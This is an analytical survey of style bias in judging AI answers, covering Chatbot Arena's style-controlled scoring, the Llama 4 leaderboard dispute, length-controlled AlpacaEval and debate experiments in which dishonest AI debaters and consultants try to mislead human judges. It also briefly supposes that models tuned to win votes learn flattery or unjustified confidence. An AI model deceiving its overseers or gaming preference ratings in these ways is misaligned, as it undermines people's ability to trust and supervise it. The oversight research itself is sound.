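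Two recent studies asked people to judge rewritten answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and made pairs of answers that differed in structure, jargon or length, then compared people's preferences with those of models. It ran similar tests for vagueness and flattery. Reward models' preferences matched people's most closely on structure, which suggests that people also tend to like well-structured answers. The reward models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did. The jargon and structure pairs come closest to isolating style, since a longer or vaguer answer usually also differs in content.

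In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve, and tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting. That isn't a bias, because clarity is a quality of the writing, and the model was often told to make the text clearer.

The judgments of trustworthiness reveal more about style bias, because neither version deserved more trust if the rewriting kept the claims and evidence. Some raters clearly trusted the human versions more, while others strongly preferred the model's. Averaging over all the raters would hide much of this because the preferences partly cancel out, so researchers should estimate style bias for each rater as well as for the group.

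These studies show what people prefer, but not how often style leads them to choose a wrong answer. Measuring that requires four versions of each answer: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. Suppose raters choose the polished version 60% of the time when both are correct, and the correct version 80% of the time when both are plain. If the two effects add on the log-odds scale, raters will choose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one about 73% of the time.

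The results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that the damage could be worse, because a confident tone may make errors harder to notice as well as earn credit itself. If it also halved the advantage of being correct, on the same scale, the plain correct answer would win only about 57% of the time. Comparing two correct answers in different styles would not show whether tone hides errors, because neither answer contains one.

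## Chatbot Arena's statistical control for style

Researchers can deliberately change an answer's style in an experiment, but the experiment covers only the questions and answers they prepared. Chatbot Arena has collected far more votes, on questions its visitors choose, but nobody controls how the answers differ. Its researchers therefore estimate the effect of style afterwards and subtract it from each model's score.

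A group based mainly at UC Berkeley opened the site in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors who prefer neither of the two answers can vote for a tie or for "both are bad", and the site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

Voters receive no guidelines, training or practice items. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they thought it would be difficult to get so many people to apply one grading rubric. Choosing between two answers removes differences in how harshly voters grade, but each voter still decides what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

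To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge two samples of the same pairs and look up the facts. Visitors agreed with individual students on 73% to 83% of pairs, while two students agreed with each other on 79% in one sample and 90% in the other. The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because every pair compared GPT-4 Turbo with a weaker model. Leaving ties aside, always picking GPT-4 Turbo would have matched the first student's choice on about 89% of the pairs with Llama 2, while the actual voters matched it on 73%. With enough votes, random mistakes needn't change the models' ranking, but a shared preference for long answers can.

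### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, s, and assumes that the odds of A beating B are s_A / s_B. If β is the logarithm of s, then

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

Written as a probability, this is the formula that reward models use for single outputs, applied here to whole language models.

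If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 3 to 1, so β_A − β_B is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, those odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance, that A beats C, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

Real votes rarely fit together so neatly. If A and C do meet and A wins only 70 times out of 100, no three strengths can match all three results. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable, which means maximising this sum over all votes:

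Σ [Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)]

Y is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted probability that it would win. At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Adding the same amount to every β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the leaderboard has to fix one model's score and measure the others from it. Multiplying β by 400/ln 10, about 174, puts the scores on the scale of chess ratings, where A leads B by 191 points.

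Chatbot Arena first used Elo updates, as Wu and Aji did. An Elo rating depends on the order in which the votes arrive, while a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because its scores are better for statistical estimation.

### Adding length and formatting

In August 2024, the site's researchers added style to this formula. Their account, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, carries the name of the organisation that then ran the site. It describes two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on substance but fond of long, well-formatted answers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry score combines both qualities in one number. To separate them, LMSYS used

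log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce. Each coefficient γ measures how much voters favour the corresponding feature, and the fit estimates it together with the strengths.

A difference of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it doubles an answer of 20. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the sum for the two answers:

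(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

This gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. LMSYS then normalises these ratios so that the coefficients can be compared. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, A's answer is one standard deviation longer, the formatting is the same, and the length coefficient is 0.25. The log-odds of A winning are 0 + 0.25, so A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or about 56% of votes. If this happened on every question, an ordinary fit would put A about 43 points ahead. The style-controlled fit attributes the extra votes to length and gives the two models the same score. If B were stronger by 0.25 in log-odds, the votes would split evenly and the style-controlled fit would rank B first.

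Votes between two models provide little information about the effect of length if the length gap between their answers never changes. If model A's answers were always twice as long as model B's, A's wins could come from its strength or from the length of its answers. The useful votes are those where the gap is larger or smaller than usual for that pair. If A does better against B when its answer is unusually long, the length coefficient rises, and the fit then applies that coefficient to the whole gap, including the part that never changes.

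### What changed in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. With all four features included, using one standard deviation more lists raises a model's share of the votes against an equally strong model from 50% to only 50.8%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. This overlap may also explain some of the apparent preference for lists and bold text that Zhang and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena votes.

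The control changed the order of some well-known models. These are their overall ranks:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones but fell behind most of them once style was controlled for. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on how unusual its style is as well as on what voters like.

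On the site's hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B was sixth overall before and after the full control and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

Ranks can exaggerate these changes. Chiang and colleagues describe a method that ranks a model by counting the competitors whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own. Four of the six models in the table could therefore share sixth place. When many models have similar scores, a model that loses a few points can drop several places.

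### The experimental version of Llama 4

Developers can also tune a model to what voters like. In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 models, and a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental appeared near the top of the leaderboard. The public could download a different version of Maverick.

Meta's launch announcement had described the ranked model as an experimental chat version, and the company said it experiments with many custom variants. The platform replied that Meta's interpretation of the platform's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and that Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to optimise for human preference. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and updated its policies.

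The two accounts largely agree about what the model was but differ over how clearly Meta should have labelled it. Nothing in either suggests that the votes were fake, and people who voted for the experimental model apparently did prefer its answers. But a developer deciding whether to download Meta's model would have seen a different model's score. The incentive to score well was also strong because, as Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

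Arena extended its style control that same month because recent models had begun to sound more emotional. The extension, which it called sentiment control, added the number of emojis and the tone of the chatbot's replies. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the replies by tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was happy or sad. With these features included, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

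Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena's team thinks this may come from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted and a half-hearted insult is a worse answer.

These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the replies, so some of the advantage may come from good models that happen to be cheerful. The experimental Llama 4's fall is more informative because the fit adjusted for the models' strengths. It suggests that formatting, emojis and tone explain part of that model's lead, though a friendly reply may also have been more helpful.

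Style control reduces the benefit of tuning for votes, but only for features in the formula. A model trained to win votes could also learn flattery, humour or unjustified confidence, none of which had its own term. Researchers can add a term for each once they notice it, but models may already have benefited by then.

### How Arena adjusts its scores now

According to its *FAQ*, Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style. For text, images, search and documents, Arena publishes scores with and without style control, so anyone can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

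In August 2025, the platform noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied which features mattered there (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

Arena has since added terms for biases unrelated to how an answer is written. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models made by the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026, Arena gave each bias its own coefficient and began counting the votes from these comparisons.

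The platform also discards some votes before it fits the scores. In July 2025, it reported that removing repeated prompts cut about 10% of votes, and removing conversations in which someone tried to find out a model's identity cut less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has excluded people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters can exclude someone who votes at random, but they can't remove a preference for longer answers that many voters share.

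After the Llama 4 dispute, Arena tightened its rules about which models could appear on the leaderboard. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the leaderboard will include only models that are generally available to the public. Arena may still test a model anonymously before its release, but it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

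### Does the control remove too much?

The most serious concern about style control is that it may also remove credit for substance. LMSYS acknowledged this from the start, writing that "our analysis is still observational" and that length may correlate with quality in ways the formula misses. It gave the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right.

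Suppose model A's answers include a useful step that model B's leave out. The step makes A's answers one standard deviation longer, and A wins 62% of votes entirely because of the step, which is a log-odds advantage of 0.5. If the length coefficient is 0.25, the control removes half of this deserved advantage and leaves A with a score that predicts a 56% win rate.

The coefficient itself can be wrong for the same reason. It comes largely from questions on which a model's answer was longer than usual, and the model may have had more to say on those questions. The coefficient would then overstate voters' preference for length, because it would include some of the value of the extra information. It could also understate that preference if a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, because its longer answers would then tend to be worse.

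LMSYS planned to settle this with randomised trials of length and formatting. When the platform added tone and emojis to its controls in 2025, it again described its analysis as observational and warned that answers with a positive tone might simply be better. Until someone runs such trials, the controlled ranking is best read alongside the uncontrolled one. A model gets full credit for votes associated with length in the ordinary score, but none in the controlled score. If voters like long answers partly for their content and partly for their appearance, a fair score would probably lie between the two, at least for length.

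A similar leaderboard shows how hard it is to decide what counts as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes that people cast while using Scale's chat application. The application occasionally offers to compare the current model's next reply with another model's. Users can decline before seeing either reply, and the application hides which model wrote which.

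Length had a large effect here too. The left-hand reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI controls for length and formatting, and also for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower reply. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

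Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder, which is sometimes true. Versions of Claude that reason at length before replying did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not on easier ones. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. The control may have discounted some votes that rewarded better answers rather than slower ones.

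*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The benchmark had favoured long answers, so the researchers fitted a regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of each request. They then calculated what the win rate would have been if the length difference were zero.

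Dubois and colleagues divide the difference in length by its standard deviation and apply the tanh function, which levels off for large values, so the ten-thousandth word counts for less than the hundredth. They also fit a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena uses one for all models. With separate coefficients, a developer could cheat by cutting off the answers to questions its model did badly on, because the regression would attribute those losses to length. To prevent this, they limited the size of the length coefficient so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model's weakness first.

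To test the correction, the researchers asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Before the correction, the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% with the concise instruction to 64.3% with the detailed one. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. This is good evidence that the correction removes most of the benefit of padding, because the researchers changed the length themselves. The remaining difference could be due to bias or to the value of the details missing from the concise answers.

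The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But this result was published before the Arena had any style control, so AlpacaEval was being compared with a ranking that itself favored longer answers. The result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored long answers more than human voters did, but it can't show how much length swayed the voters.

### One coefficient for every voter

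A coefficient that is right on average may be wrong for almost every voter. Suppose half the voters ignore length and the other half have a length coefficient of 0.5. When two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the first half split evenly and the second half choose the longer answer 62% of the time. Together they choose it 56% of the time, the same as if every voter had a coefficient of 0.25. The control corrects too much for the first group and too little for the second. The coefficient will also change if the mix of voters changes, even if each voter's preferences stay the same.

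Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for differences of this kind by ranking models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each person's ranking with the overall one, including only models the person had voted on. With Elo ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.43. With Bradley-Terry scores it was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that an overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

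People surely want different things from a chatbot, but these correlations don't show how much their tastes differ. The users had entered an average of 59 different requests, and the data covered 20 models. At one vote per request, each model would appear about six times in a typical user's votes. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same taste. A model that won all its votes would have no finite Bradley-Terry score, because a higher score would always fit the data better. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the large gap between them is probably due more to unstable estimates than to the researchers' explanation, that Bradley-Terry is better at detecting personal taste.

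They tested whether the average correlations differed from zero. It would be more useful to compare them with the correlations expected if all the users shared the overall ranking and cast the same number of votes. Researchers could simulate those votes, or split each real user's votes in half and check whether the halves agree more with each other than with other users' votes.

Most voters make too few comparisons to support a personal ranking. On SEAL Showdown, about 60% of participants made three or fewer. But a regression that treats each voter's length coefficient as a draw from a shared distribution can estimate how widely the coefficient varies across voters, even if it can't estimate any one voter's coefficient well. That would show whether 0.25 describes most voters or is an average of people who ignore length and people who care about it a great deal.

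## Two debate experiments that trained their judges

Arena's voters receive no training, and most of their questions have no answer key, so nobody can count how often style leads them to a wrong answer. Debate researchers can use questions with known answers to train judges and then measure their accuracy and confidence calibration. Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate and hired people to judge them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

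Michael and colleagues trained their judges by telling them the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues did so only in the first week, later dropped almost a third of the judges, and gave the rest no more feedback.

### Stories the judges could not read

Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used only those about old science fiction stories. They kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with no time limit. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

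The debaters could read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, and could rarely guess the answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. In earlier experiments with QuALITY, judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, and one or two turns of debate didn't help them. Michael and colleagues suggest that those judges may have relied on their skimming and paid little attention to the debaters.

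In one of the stories, *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The dishonest debater argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, citing a line in which Pashkov favors any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater quoted a later scene in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge's probability for the correct answer started at 50%, fell to 30%, rose to 60%, and ended at 99%.

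In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and never quoted the scene with the stolen car. The judge asked for evidence on the other side and suspected some was missing, but still ended up 60% confident in the wrong answer. These two transcripts illustrate the protocols, but Michael and colleagues picked them because they were interesting, so they don't show how often each protocol works.

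### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

The first part, the logarithmic scoring rule, gives 0 to a judge who was certain and right, −1 to one who said 50%, and an unlimited penalty to one who was certain and wrong. Suppose a judge believes answer A is 80% likely to be correct. The table shows the judge's expected score for reporting different probabilities for A, before any penalty for extra rounds.

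| Reported probability | Score if A is correct | Score if A is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 65% | −0.62 | −1.51 | −0.80 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The honest report does best. Reporting 95% would earn a slightly better score four times out of five, but the fifth time would cost more than the other four gained. The same is true for any belief. If the judge believes q and reports p, the expected score is

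q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. A leaderboard that only counted correct verdicts would not be strictly proper, because a judge would get the same credit for a correct verdict at 51% confidence as at 99%.

The penalty for extra rounds doesn't depend on the reported probability, so judges still have the same incentive to report honestly. It is meant to make judges stop when they are unlikely to learn much from another round. Without it, a debate could continue until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

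Suppose a judge who is 90% confident thinks that one more round would raise their confidence to 95% eight times out of nine and lower it to 50% the other time. The round would raise their expected score from −0.47 to −0.37, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for continuing. Still, judges often stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round took time and effort that the penalty didn't account for.

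The screen showed judges the score they would get for each answer if it turned out to be correct. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side. Three leaderboards ranked people by their average scores as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score, so most of the incentive to compete came from the leaderboards.

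A leaderboard can weaken the incentive to be honest, though. The rule rewards honesty in judges who want the highest average over many debates, which is what the researchers asked them to aim for. A judge who mainly wants to finish first after a few debates may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky.

### Feedback after every debate

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. The group was skilled, but the researchers among them knew what the study was testing.

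After each debate, the judge learned the correct answer and explained on a form why they had got it right or wrong. They also assessed how sound their reasoning had been, given the information they had. This assessment is useful for training because a judge can reason well from misleading evidence and still pick the wrong answer.

The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong. Judges learned to ask a consultant to extend specific quotations and to demand evidence against the other answer. They were also advised not to believe a debater just because the debater engaged with them, which is a warning about style. The participants had plenty of practice with debates by the time these meetings became regular, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters.

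Judges developed some shared standards without being instructed to. Irving and colleagues originally proposed that a debater caught lying should lose automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still tended to turn strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

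Judges who see the correct answer after every debate may also learn what QuALITY's question writers tend to ask and what mistakes they make. That helps them on later QuALITY questions but may not help them supervise an AI system on a different task.

### Accurate judges who were sometimes too sure

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

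| Setting | Number | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers didn't assign the two conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and didn't design the consultancy condition until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.0487). But that adjustment can't remove the effect of practice, and the judges had practised debates for months before they saw a consultancy.

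When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted the verdicts into 10-point ranges of confidence and compared each range's average confidence with its accuracy:

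calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the range) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 53 right, then gives 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 32 right. The judge's overall average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, but they were overconfident by about 7 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.08.

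Small samples inflate this measure. If verdicts were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would show an error of about 0.06 on 154 verdicts and 0.07 on 96 by chance. This explains little of the gap between 0.11 and 0.17, but it means the true error for judges of human debates was below 0.11.

Those judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they assigned an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. The logarithmic rule penalizes this overconfidence heavily. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, while an equally accurate judge who says 88% scores −0.53.

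Overconfidence also lowered the judges' average scores. In human debate, the average was −0.89, or about −0.75 without the penalty for extra rounds. If the judges had said 84% for their preferred answer every time, they would have averaged −0.63. In human consultancy, the average without the penalty was about −1.04, slightly worse than if the judges had said 50% every time, even though they picked the right answer in 74% of cases.

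*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast among judges who already had views on the subject. Their average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

Michael and colleagues also read every human debate that the judge got wrong. They report percentages, which fit a total of 24 debates. In six of these, the judge stopped after one round, and in two, the judge stopped immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. Requiring one more round in both situations would be an easy fix. In 11 of the debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

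Judges made only two of the 24 mistakes because rhetoric and style persuaded them, and three because they relied on superficial behavior. These counts are reassuring but can't measure style bias. The researchers looked only at wrong verdicts, so a judge who followed the better speaker and happened to be right would not be counted. They also had to infer each judge's reasons from the transcript and the feedback forms.

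### From 30 judges to 21

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that recruits annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 practice debates and consultancies and saw the correct answer after each one. The practice questions were easy ones about magazine articles, while the main experiment used hard questions about science fiction.

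The researchers separated them because people may one day have to supervise AI systems on questions that nobody can answer. Judges would then have to train on easier questions and apply what they learned to harder ones. For the same reason, the researchers didn't want to use an answer key for the hard questions to select judges.

In the second week, everyone judged another 24 cases, this time with hard questions and no feedback. The researchers measured how often each person agreed with the consensus, and they graded the written explanations as high, medium or low quality. They removed everyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement or had a low grade for explanations, leaving 21 judges.

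The practice week also included a confidence score based on squared error. This quadratic rule is strictly proper too, but many judges found it confusing and thought they should always give the most confident answer available. Their mistake is understandable. A judge who is 80% sure expects a squared error of 0.16 from answering 80% and only 0.18 from answering 95%, and the 95% answer scores better on four questions out of five.

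After the selection, the researchers removed the score and asked judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. They also had the judges complete a one-to-two-hour calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. A proper scoring rule apparently isn't enough if people don't understand it. Michael and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by showing judges the possible scores on screen before they decided.

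The 21 judges then spent five weeks on trial versions of the experiment while the researchers changed the debaters, prompts and word limits. The final test had 47 new questions and produced 953 judgments over four weeks. The judges received no feedback during either stage, so that continued learning wouldn't make later cases look easier than earlier ones.

### Controls on length, quotations and position

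In the final test, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, debated for three rounds. For each speech, the software generated 16 versions and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so transcripts had at most 900 words under either protocol. Debate therefore could not have helped judges simply by giving them more to read.

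Michael and colleagues had also given consultants twice the debaters' limit of 750 characters per turn, which included up to 250 characters of quotation. Such limits reduce differences in length within a debate but don't remove them. Under Khan and colleagues' rules, one debater could write 75 words and the other 150.

Khan and colleagues set strict length limits because they had found that model judges favored longer arguments. In a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and those with more words won more often. This doesn't show how human judges respond to length, and the longer arguments may have contained more evidence.

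In one trial experiment with human judges, debaters wrote 80 to 110 words per argument in one condition and 300 to 350 in the other. Across all the trials and the final test, human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. But both debaters in a given debate had the same word limits, so the trial couldn't show whether people favor the wordier side.

Software also checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Judges saw matching quotations in green and all others in yellow. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a scene, and a judge who hadn't read the story would have no way to tell.

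The quotation check also let the researchers test the effects of evidence and argument separately, at least for model judges. These judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The debaters' arguments therefore seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Human judges might respond differently, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

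A debater can still mislead a judge with verified quotations by leaving out the passage that matters. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

The software randomised which answer appeared first and which side each consultant argued. It did not ensure that every judge saw equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, because an exact balance would have given a judge who had believed the first few a reason to doubt the rest. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues showed judges the latest speeches only after both debaters had finished, to keep the timing from revealing who was dishonest.

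### Underconfident judges and the 75% threshold

In the final test, human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Debate had a clear advantage when judges only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and a weaker one when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048). Letting debate judges ask questions didn't make them more accurate, although Michael and colleagues had considered this an important part of their design.

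The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they were underconfident. They gave their confidence in steps of 5 points, with a maximum of 95% and no option to say 50%.

Confidence can help a supervisor decide which verdicts to use. In the debates without questions, Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict below 75% confidence. This kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. The other 35% of cases would have to be decided another way, such as by a second debate or an expert who can read the story.

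These figures also show how underconfident the judges were. If 88% of all the verdicts were correct, about 77% of the discarded ones must have been correct, but the judges had given each of those a confidence of 70% or less. The 95% maximum can't explain this gap, because their confidence in these verdicts was well below it.

The maximum does make it hard to compare the two studies at the top of the scale, where the earlier study's judges were overconfident, because nobody in the later study could say 99%. The calibration game may also have made its judges more cautious, and so may the fact that they never learned how often they were right.

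A threshold that works for one group of judges may therefore fail for another. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time in the later study, while those with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time in the earlier one. The questions and debaters also differed, so anyone who plans to use a threshold should first test it with the same judges on similar questions with known answers.

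### Selecting judges without an answer key

Michael and colleagues chose people with relevant experience and relied on feedback to improve them. Khan and colleagues recruited more widely and used agreement to decide whom to keep. Selecting judges by agreement is faster than giving them months of feedback, which is expensive and requires correct answers throughout. Because selection by agreement needs no answer key, it can also work on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

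However, it can keep raters who share a bias, like the earlier pair who always chose the longer answer, and remove careful applicants who disagree with them. Grading explanations might catch some of this, but Khan and colleagues graded them on writing quality. An applicant can write a fluent explanation for a bad verdict, so this part of the selection was itself open to style bias.

After choosing the judges, the researchers checked their accuracy and found that it ranked people in much the same order as agreement did. This is good evidence that the filter worked on these questions. However, the two rankings should be similar whenever most judges are usually right, because the consensus is then close to the answer key. The check is weaker evidence that the filter would work on questions most people get wrong, which are the ones where supervisors most need good judges.

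Like the short screening tests for raters, 24 questions are too few to measure a judge's skill precisely. In the earlier study, the top two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If they judged 18 each, a judge whose true accuracy is 84% would get all 18 right about 4% of the time. With up to 19 judges, one or two perfect records could be luck.

### Neither study tested the training

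Both studies had accurate judges, but neither shows how much of that accuracy came from training, because neither had an untrained group for comparison. Comparing early verdicts with later ones wouldn't show this either, because the participants changed during the first study and the debaters and questions changed during the second. The second study also can't isolate the effect of selection, since the nine people dropped didn't take the final test.

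Comparing the two studies doesn't help much. Judges who received constant feedback were right in 84% of debates, and those who received it for one week were right in 88%. But one group judged people and the other judged language models, under different rules and on partly different questions.

Results from other debate experiments have the same limitation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and reports that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Even the higher figure is far below the accuracy in the two older studies, but harder questions or weaker debaters could explain the gap as easily as less training. The paper also presents a rise in accuracy on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, as evidence that the benefit carried over. The reported p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is no evidence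 that judges learned anything they could use elsewhere.

A direct test of training would randomly assign new judges to be trained or not, then show both groups the same debates. Testing selection would require keeping some rejected applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 89%, researchers would need about 730 verdicts in each group, nearly five times the number of human debates that Michael and colleagues collected. They would need even more because verdicts from the same judge, or on the same question, are correlated.

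## An experiment that changed only the rhetoric of one debater

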